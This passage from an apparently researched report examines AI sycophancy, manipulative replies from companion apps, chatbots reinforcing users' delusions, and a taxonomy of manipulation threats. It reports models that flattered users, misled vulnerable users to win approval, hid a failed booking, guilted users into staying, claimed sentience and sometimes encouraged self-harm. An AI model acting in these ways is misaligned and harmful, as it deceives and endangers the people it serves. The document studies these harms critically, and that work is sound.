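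Another company's engineers reached a similar conclusion about thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained programs to predict which replies would earn a thumbs-up, but decided the predictions were unsafe to use directly as a reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the programs learned to favour flattery. The team instead used them in a smaller role, to help rank candidate replies for the training data.

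They kept training for engagement, however. Most versions released to the public increased engagement, and one raised their measure of how much people used the chatbots by 18 percent. The paper's main measures of reply quality include preachiness, emojis and needless refusals, but not sycophancy. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent over the 15 versions, which may mean the chatbots became more pleasant, more sycophantic or both.

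Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that their version of this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it no more sycophantic than before. But it depends on a program that can reliably recognise agreement, which people often express by leaving things out.

### What flattering advice does to people

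Flattery can do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how it affects people who ask for advice about their relationships.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so far more often. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, including deceit and forgery. The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average difference in percentage points across three sets of questions, because the human rate on one set was zero, which makes a percentage increase impossible to calculate.

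That set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. But the models could give only one of two verdicts, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, so tossing a coin would have produced about the same result. Testing the models on posts whose writers were in the right would help to show whether they were lenient or just poor judges.

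The experiments with people are stronger. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings of people who received flattering replies differed from those of the others.

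| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, as expected, since they knew much more about the dispute than the chatbot did. Still, a single conversation reduced their willingness to make amends by about 10 percent. Neither the reply's tone nor whether it was labelled as AI-written made a clear difference to these judgements, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Participants who wrote to the other person in the dispute apologised or admitted fault in 75 percent of letters after a critical reply and 50 percent after a flattering one.

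People also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the flattering chatbot 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. These differences are moderate, but a company that trains on ratings or return visits would reward the chatbot that left people less ready to apologise. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so they probably didn't discount its praise as they might a friend's.

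The main weakness is that the live experiment compared flattery with condemnation rather than with honest judgment. According to the preprint, the researchers told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may therefore come from people becoming more apologetic after a scolding, and some of their preference for the flattering chatbot may be a dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made peace.

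### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Cheng's team tested its models between March and August 2025. Newer models still give in to users, especially in long conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who kept arguing for a false claim for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained factual mistakes, and another 100 assumed stereotypes were true. The researchers counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false claim as its own view.

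| Model | Factual mistakes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have found no collapses for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. The factual figures include the 2 to 8 percent of questions that the model could not answer correctly to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though a person who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

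One of the questions was how traffic lights detect cars, and few real users would argue about that for 25 turns. Ordinary conversations give a lower figure. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an Anthropic study, published by May 2026, of people asking Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of those conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The two studies measure different things, so their results can't be combined into one rate. Anthropic's results suggest that the problem is worst where there is no agreed answer to check against, and relationships are also where Cheng's team found harm.

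### Whether flattery without intent is manipulation

One could argue that a sycophantic model merely has a fault that people like, as with a bathroom scale that reads three kilos low, and that calling this fault manipulation wrongly implies a scheme. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but the cases differ enough to show where the objection applies.

It works fairly well for the GPT-4o update. The model seems to have flattered people indiscriminately, much as the scale does, and OpenAI withdrew the update when the effect became clear. It also fits most of the collapses that Tang and colleagues recorded, though for a different reason. In those conversations the user applied the pressure, and emotional appeals were the tactic most often followed by a weaker answer. Where the researchers could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position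 in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning identified agreement as a lie just before the model agreed. This is closer to giving in to a bully than to misleading someone, though it looks dishonest.

The objection is much weaker against the models that Williams and colleagues trained. A faulty scale reads low for everyone, but the therapy model gave harmful encouragement to the users who would reward it and sound advice to the rest. The booking model gave people a false belief about their tickets, which is trickery whether or not the model intended it.

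There is also some evidence of planning. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it often described misleading the user, usually saying it was for the user's own good. They warn that this reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. The model may have learned to produce excuses, since it nearly always justified whatever training had rewarded, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Either way, a user who went back to a drug on the model's advice would suffer the same harm.

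Intent matters more when deciding how to respond to manipulation. A fraudster who loses one method will look for another because he still wants the money. A model has no such motive outside its training, so changing the reward can in principle remove the behaviour, although the booking model shows that a partial change may only move it somewhere less visible. The people who choose the reward do have intentions. OpenAI could plausibly say in April 2025 that it had not foreseen the result, but the same claim would be less plausible from a developer who now trains directly on users' approval without checking the effect on the few who are easily led.

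## Chatbots, emotional attachment and shared delusions

A flattering answer can mislead someone in a single conversation, and companion apps are designed to keep people talking for months. Most of their makers earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people stay longer. Unlike the customers of the fake dating apps, the users know that they are talking to software. Many grow fond of it anyway, and a few have come to hold extraordinary beliefs that the software also expresses.

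### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app and judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

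In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the 1,000 replies to farewells were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 37 percent of all 1,200 farewells, but it is 31 percent when Flourish is included.

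De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built. The software then prompted each person to say goodbye, and the chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
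|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | (none) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

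The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3 percent, and the experiment left it out.

All five manipulative replies increased engagement, and the most effective was a promise of "one more thing". The paper reports a rise of "up to 14×", but the multiple is large mainly because people sent almost nothing after a plain farewell. People stayed less than a minute and a half longer. The comparison also favours the manipulative replies because most of them invite an answer, while "take care" ends the conversation. An innocent question might also have kept people chatting for a while.

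Those who stayed did not seem to enjoy themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the messages people sent after the other replies. Of 250 people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the companion had just pretended to grab them by the arm.

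In another experiment, 1,137 people read these exchanges and imagined using the app. Replies that used guilt or restraint made them more inclined to quit and to warn others, but the promise of one more thing did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But participants in his own study rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, so they seem to have noticed it without minding much.

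The audit can't show whether the companies planned any of this. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users create the characters. Someone may have written a possessive boyfriend because other users like possessive boyfriends. The two most common tactics in the apps were also the two least effective in the experiment, which would be surprising if companies had tuned the replies to keep people talking. Still, Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies, and a company that profits from them has little reason to look for them.

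A companion app's message that the chatbot will suffer if the user leaves is an attempt to make leaving harder, much like the pressure a high-control group applies. But people who leave such a group face real losses, whereas an app user who ignores the plea loses nothing by closing the window. Users could lose more if they have grown attached to the chatbot over time. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users described something like grief.

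### Four weeks of daily conversation

Two large trials have tested how people change over a month of regular chatbot use. In the first, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

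On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The differences between the groups were small. People who used either voice were less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. These comparisons adjust for how long people used the chatbot, which may hide part of the voices' effect because the voices led people to talk for longer.

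The trial's most noticed finding is that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so those whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more often. The trial can't separate this from any harm ChatGPT caused.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's friendliness directly. They found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten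 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares people who had the warmer versions with those who had the colder ones. The differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, except for the two health measures.

| Outcome | Difference with the warmer versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
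| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer versions lost most of their advantage in appeal within a month, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classed 23 percent of all participants as showing signs of this pattern. About one additional person showed signs of it for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

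"Dependency" may be too strong a word for this pattern. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry to finish a routine even when it has begun to bore them. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. People in a separate group of 1,506, who had talked to the chatbot only once, were about half as likely to do so.

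The range in the table rules out all but tiny effects of warmth on emotional health, good or bad. The warmer versions put people in a better mood straight after a conversation, though less so as the weeks passed. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once, so the gap may be due more to the political conversations helping than to the emotional ones doing harm. However, the comparison with people who had talked only once was not randomized.

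Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderately warm setting, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most effective setting.

Neither trial supports the idea that talking to a friendly chatbot for a few minutes a day does ordinary adults serious harm or lasting good. They provide much less evidence about people who talk to one for hours, because participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

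### When a chatbot joins in a delusion

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. In 2025, journalists began reporting on people who had developed such beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, and "AI psychosis" became the popular name. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis also involves symptoms such as hallucinations. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

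About half of the users had developed scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One discussed drugs, misdiagnosis and new discoveries in physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. Another came to believe that OpenAI was killing sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

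Moore and colleagues noticed a common sequence in which the user offered an idea and the chatbot rephrased it, extended it and told the user how original and important it was. The user could then build on the enlarged version, and the chatbot would enlarge it again. One chatbot told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages.

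Affection and belief also reinforced each other. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and it claimed to have feelings or consciousness in all but one of the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, though this may be because people enjoying a long conversation are more likely to say something romantic.

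The chatbots handled some emergencies badly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of these cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One passage of the paper gives this figure as 17 percent, but that seems to be the share in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

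Like Jean Booth's messages, these logs are unaffected by hindsight, but they come only from people whose conversations went wrong. The researchers also count summarizing what the user has just said as sycophancy, and such summaries made up 36 percent of the chatbots' messages. Any good listener does this, and GPT-4o may have done it just as often with users who came to no harm. Without those users' logs for comparison, we can't tell which of the chatbot's habits contributed to the harm.

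A follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested whether newer models would respond better. It took 589 excerpts from 18 of the users' conversations and had other models write the chatbot's next reply to each. Another model then judged the replies for delusional content, such as endorsing the user's false belief or claiming to be sentient.

| Source of the replies | Replies with delusional content |
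|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better on its second attempt. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so an average attempt was likely to be better. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt is fairer and still shows a large improvement. No model avoided the problem entirely, and newer models were not always better.

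Models did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicide rose from 30 to 41 percent. Safety tests that use only short conversations would miss this increase. The method also places each model in the middle of a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have let the conversation reach that point.

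### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, two American legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. They sued on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that tracks such cases and cites the Associated Press. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Some families also allege that ChatGPT drew users away from them by presenting itself as the one who really understood them. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

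If the allegation about families is true, it closely resembles how Donnie turned Booth against the friends who warned her. Moore and colleagues independently found some messages of this kind, in which a chatbot claimed to understand or support the user as nobody else did. But people who are becoming seriously ill often withdraw from their families anyway, and a chat log can't show whether a user would have done so without ChatGPT.

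OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Whether sycophancy caused any particular death and what the company knew beforehand are still in dispute. The Japanese tracker lists the seven cases as ongoing, and lawyers keep filing new ones. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

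### How often conversations go this way

Logs from people who came to harm can't show how common such conversations are. Anthropic has estimated this for its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

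| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against his or her values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

"Potential" means that the conversation could have had this effect, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that strangers, relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most often, the user brought a suspicion, asked whether it was crazy, and treated each confirmation as proof. Claude seldom invented the story. Other users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and some said "it wasn't me".

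A few users treated Claude as a cult leader. They called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. The leaders of Heaven's Gate spent years teaching their followers to defer like this, but these users seem to have given Claude its authority themselves.

The rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. Users also gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on user approval could make the problem worse.

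These figures are rough. Anthropic reports that more than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one count as agreeing. Errors matter a great deal when a category is so rare. The 0.076 percent amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in every 2,000, about 750 of those would be mistakes. The signs of actual harm are probably an undercount, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Rates per conversation also differ from rates per person, and a delusion may develop over hundreds of conversations.

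### The case for doubt

If two people in 10,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 200,000 people among a billion chatbot users. Many of them would tell a chatbot what they had come to believe. Journalists, lawyers and support groups could then find hundreds of alarming conversations even if chatbots had never made anyone ill.

OpenAI's own estimate has the same limitation. In October 2025, the company reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, which is at least 560,000 of the more than 800 million people using it each week at the time. The figure shows that many people in a crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not how many would have been well without it.

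Technology has also featured in delusions for a long time. A famous 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have also built books, films and music into their delusions. Unlike a film, a chatbot can answer a person who asks whether it contains a message for him. Carlbring and Andersson accept that its tendency to agree may reinforce psychotic thinking.

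The best clinical evidence so far comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. The search found 28 patients (0.013 percent) whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. Chatbot use had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of them, and seemed to have brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

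This supports sceptics of the most dramatic claim, that chatbots drive healthy people mad, but it is less reassuring about people at the start of an illness. Of the 28, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Someone beginning to wonder whether the neighbours are spying on him may still be open to persuasion, so a chatbot's answer could matter most then.

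The low rate is probably an underestimate, because a patient was counted only if a clinician had asked or heard about AI use and written it down. Bergson and colleagues also had a category for delusions that a chatbot and a patient develop together through dialogue, which is what Moore's logs seem to show, but they put no patients in it. Chat logs can show who suggested what, unlike a doctor's note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT", but the logs come from a small, self-selected group. Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of evidence on a large scale.

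Individual cases have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed substance use. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The chatbot may not have started the episode, but it could have made him harder to treat.

Most of the other psychiatric literature is theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, adds that AI psychosis is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. But a developer doesn't need to settle the question of cause before training a model to stop agreeing with people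 who believe they are being persecuted. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model can agree with them far less often.

### Groups around "awakened" personas

In September 2025, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, described something more like a movement than a private delusion shared by one person and a chatbot. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had supposedly become psychotic. She found people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened. She called these characters "spiral personas" because they shared a quasi-religious interest in spirals and recursion.

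Lopez concluded that psychosis was the wrong category. Most of these users had not lost touch with reality, and many seemed to be doing no worse than before. She was struck that the personas persuaded people to do things on their behalf, including helping to awaken more personas. She called the relationship parasitic in most cases.

The personas can spread without anyone planning it. A user posts text that a chatbot wrote, and someone else pastes it into another chatbot, which takes on a similar character and writes more of the same. Texts that prompt readers to copy them will spread, as chain letters do, and the others will disappear. This can happen even if the personas have no goals, since the underlying model only needs to continue the kind of text it receives.

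Moore's chat logs provide some independent support. Several users developed rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot across conversations. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, and pasted the result into many new conversations. The chatbot then told the user that the text had created a kind of consciousness.

Some of this resembles recruitment to the Unification Church in the 1960s, which depended on close bonds and daily contact with believers. A persona can provide both, and an online forum adds other people who agree. Members may recruit others, but they have no leader like Miss Lee to direct them and no communal house, and nobody in Lopez's account is obviously collecting money. Someone who loses interest can leave by closing the chat, unless he believes that this would abandon a conscious being.

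One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that users may think they are giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. This seems to better explain why people take part, and it also fits the Unification Church, whose recruiters mostly believed they were saving the world. It is compatible with Lopez's account of how the texts spread, since altruism gives users a good reason to pass them on.

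Lopez's evidence is much weaker than Barker's on the Unification Church. Lopez read what people chose to post, and some accounts may have belonged to pranksters or to people enjoying a shared piece of fiction. Nobody seems to have counted the people who pasted one of these texts into a chatbot, read a few lines about spirals and went back to using it as before, whereas Barker did count the workshop guests who never joined.

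## Which tactics AI can reproduce, and a classification of the threats

A spiral persona can flatter a user and ask for his help without wanting anything, while a scam worker who does the same has a quota to meet. Comparing the cases tactic by tactic shows how many of a manipulator's methods depend on someone having a plan.

In the table, a tactic needs intent if it would hardly ever arise unless someone planned it. The next two columns separate behaviour that arose in training or conversation from cases in which people used AI to carry out the tactic. The last column rates the evidence that AI systems produce the tactic, not the evidence that it works on people, which is usually harder to establish.

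| Tactic | Needs intent? | AI by accident | AI used deliberately | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | No | A model in training learned to treat the gullible 2 percent of simulated users differently | The dating-app studio's software marked users who had become suspicious | Good in simulation, thin elsewhere |
| Intense attention | No | ChatGPT flattered users after the April 2025 update | Personas on the fake dating apps | Strong |
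| Mirroring | No | Chatbots adopted users' opinions and returned their romantic interest | Scam workers had ChatGPT draft replies to victims | Strong for accident, indirect for misuse |
| Staged self-disclosure | Only the staging | Chatbots claimed to have feelings, in no planned order | The model in the week-long trial followed a plan that grew more personal | Good |
| Secrecy and isolation | Secrecy usually does | Some chatbots told users that nobody else understood them | Scammers who use AI move targets to private apps, but people make that decision | Weak |
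| Rising commitments | Usually | Delusional conversations produced ever larger claims, but no planned demands | Experiments led up to one request, not a series | Weak |
| Invented crisis | Almost always | No clear case | The trial's persona claimed to be ill | Good for misuse only |
| Control of information | No | Models left out dangers and hid a failed booking | The dating-app personas had to deny being bots | Good |
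| Group pressure | Almost always | No clear case | Scammers scripted a WhatsApp group of invented investors | One documented network |
| Exit costs | No | People grew sadder about parting from a warm chatbot | Unclear, since companies may not have planned their apps' pleas to stay | Good for small costs, none for large ones |
| Renewed approach after exposure | Usually | No clear case | No clear case, though fraudsters have long done it themselves | None |

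The accidental cases mostly involve tactics that bring a quick reward. An agreeable reply, or one with an omission the user doesn't notice, can get a thumbs-up within seconds. A small request that prepares someone for a larger one next month gets no reward at the time. Most of the training in these cases rewarded single replies or short conversations, so it did little to reinforce the slower tactics.

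If this explanation is right, changes in training could fill the gaps in the table. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping subscribers for a year, the model might learn slow tactics, such as building up commitments or winning back people who had left. Nobody seems to have tested this. The gaps are also only weak evidence that accidental versions of these tactics don't exist, because few researchers have followed a chatbot and its users for long enough to see one.

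### When warmth is a warning sign

Intense attention has the strongest evidence in the table, but it is the weakest sign of manipulation. A good friend or a therapist also listens closely, remembers details and accepts what people confide. Warmth alone made no measurable difference to emotional health in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a chatbot's kindness isn't harmful in itself.

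A hypothetical example shows why warmth alone is a poor sign of manipulation. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 long conversations are manipulative and that all 100 are very warm. If a fifth of the harmless ones are just as warm, an alarm triggered by warmth will go off about 20,000 times, and about one in 200 of those alarms will be correct. Now suppose the alarm goes off only if the other party also discourages the user from talking to friends. If that happens in half of the manipulative conversations and one in 1,000 of the harmless warm ones, there will be about 70 alarms, of which about 50 will be correct.

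How a chatbot responds when a user resists is therefore more informative than how kind it was beforehand. Donnie accepted everything Jean Booth told him until she doubted him, and then he berated her for two days. A supportive friend might also be hurt by her doubts, but would not object to her asking someone else.

A sycophantic chatbot would pass this test easily, since it lets users contradict it. But it would fail a test of whether it can deliver unwelcome news, which good support sometimes requires. Someone about to send his savings to a stranger needs to hear that this looks like fraud, and a chatbot that can't tell him so is not supporting him, however warm its tone.

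### Crises and crowds

An invented crisis needs a specific falsehood, such as an accident on the way to the airport, and usually a deadline. Training a model on people's approval gives it no obvious reason to invent one, since most people dislike emergencies. In the closest accidental cases, the user already suspects a crisis and the chatbot makes it more convincing. For example, when people asked Claude whether strangers or relatives were persecuting them, it sometimes confirmed the suspicion in capital letters.

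This difference appears in much of the table. In the accidental cases, a chatbot mostly amplified something the user had supplied, such as an opinion, a romantic feeling or a theory of physics, whereas fraudsters supply the falsehood themselves. Exceptions include the model that told simulated users it had booked their tickets, and companion characters that claimed a goodbye would hurt them. These show that a model can introduce a falsehood without anyone planning it, although each was a single claim rather than a sustained story like Donnie's.

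Group pressure seems to need several voices, and a chatbot normally provides only one. A model could still tell a user that everyone agrees with him, or several agents built on the same model could agree with one another in a shared chat. Either could put pressure on someone without anyone planning it, but none of the cases documents this. On the forums for spiral personas, people provide the agreement. Scammers can supply several voices themselves by writing every participant's messages.

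### Six categories of threat

Knowing which tactic was used isn't enough to decide who should stop it. The same flattering message is a matter for the police if a fraudster directed it, but if nobody did, the remedy is to train the AI differently. The six categories below are this reference's own synthesis of the cases, not an established classification. They are based on who sets the aim, who gains, whether the person knows a machine is involved, and what makes it hard to leave.

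| Category | Who sets the aim | Who gains | Does the person know it is a machine? | What hinders leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's instrument | A criminal | The criminal | Usually not | Love, hope, shame and money already lost |
| A recruiter for a group or cause | The group | The group or its leaders | Sometimes | Friends, beliefs and eventually a home |
| A product built to hold its users | A company | The company | Yes | Attachment and habit |
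| A side effect of training | Nobody, though a developer chose the reward | Often nobody, sometimes the developer | Yes | Very little, but users may see no reason to leave |
| Mutual escalation between user and assistant | Neither at the start | Usually nobody | Yes, though many come to think it is conscious | A shared belief, or a feeling of duty to the chatbot |
| A model pursuing an aim of its own | The model | Whatever the aim serves | Either | Whatever the model can use |

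### People who direct a model at someone else

A model is a fraudster's instrument if someone outside the conversation uses it to deceive the person it is talking to and take their money. The fake dating apps are the best evidence of this, because Anthropic could examine both the studio's instructions and the personas' replies. A shy man who has a chatbot write his messages on a dating site is a borderline case. He hides the fact that a chatbot writes them, but he wants the relationship he is offering, so this isn't romance fraud.

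The payment is the most dependable place to interrupt a fraud, because every version needs one and a model that makes conversation cheaper does not provide bank accounts in other people's names. But the payment comes late, when a victim may already trust the fraudster more than a bank clerk. Dating sites and model providers could act earlier if they noticed one customer operating thousands of affectionate personas.

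A recruiter's model tries to bring someone into a group or cause while hiding what membership will demand. None of the cases shows a model doing this for a high-control group, so the evidence is indirect. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with almost no requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion, without being tricked into it.

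Kowal and colleagues measured whether models would try to persuade, not whether they succeeded. Nine in ten of the workshop guests Barker studied did not join, even after a weekend with recruiters, and a few paragraphs from a chatbot would probably persuade a smaller share. However, a model can approach far more people than a church can invite to a weekend, so it could do harm even with a low success rate.

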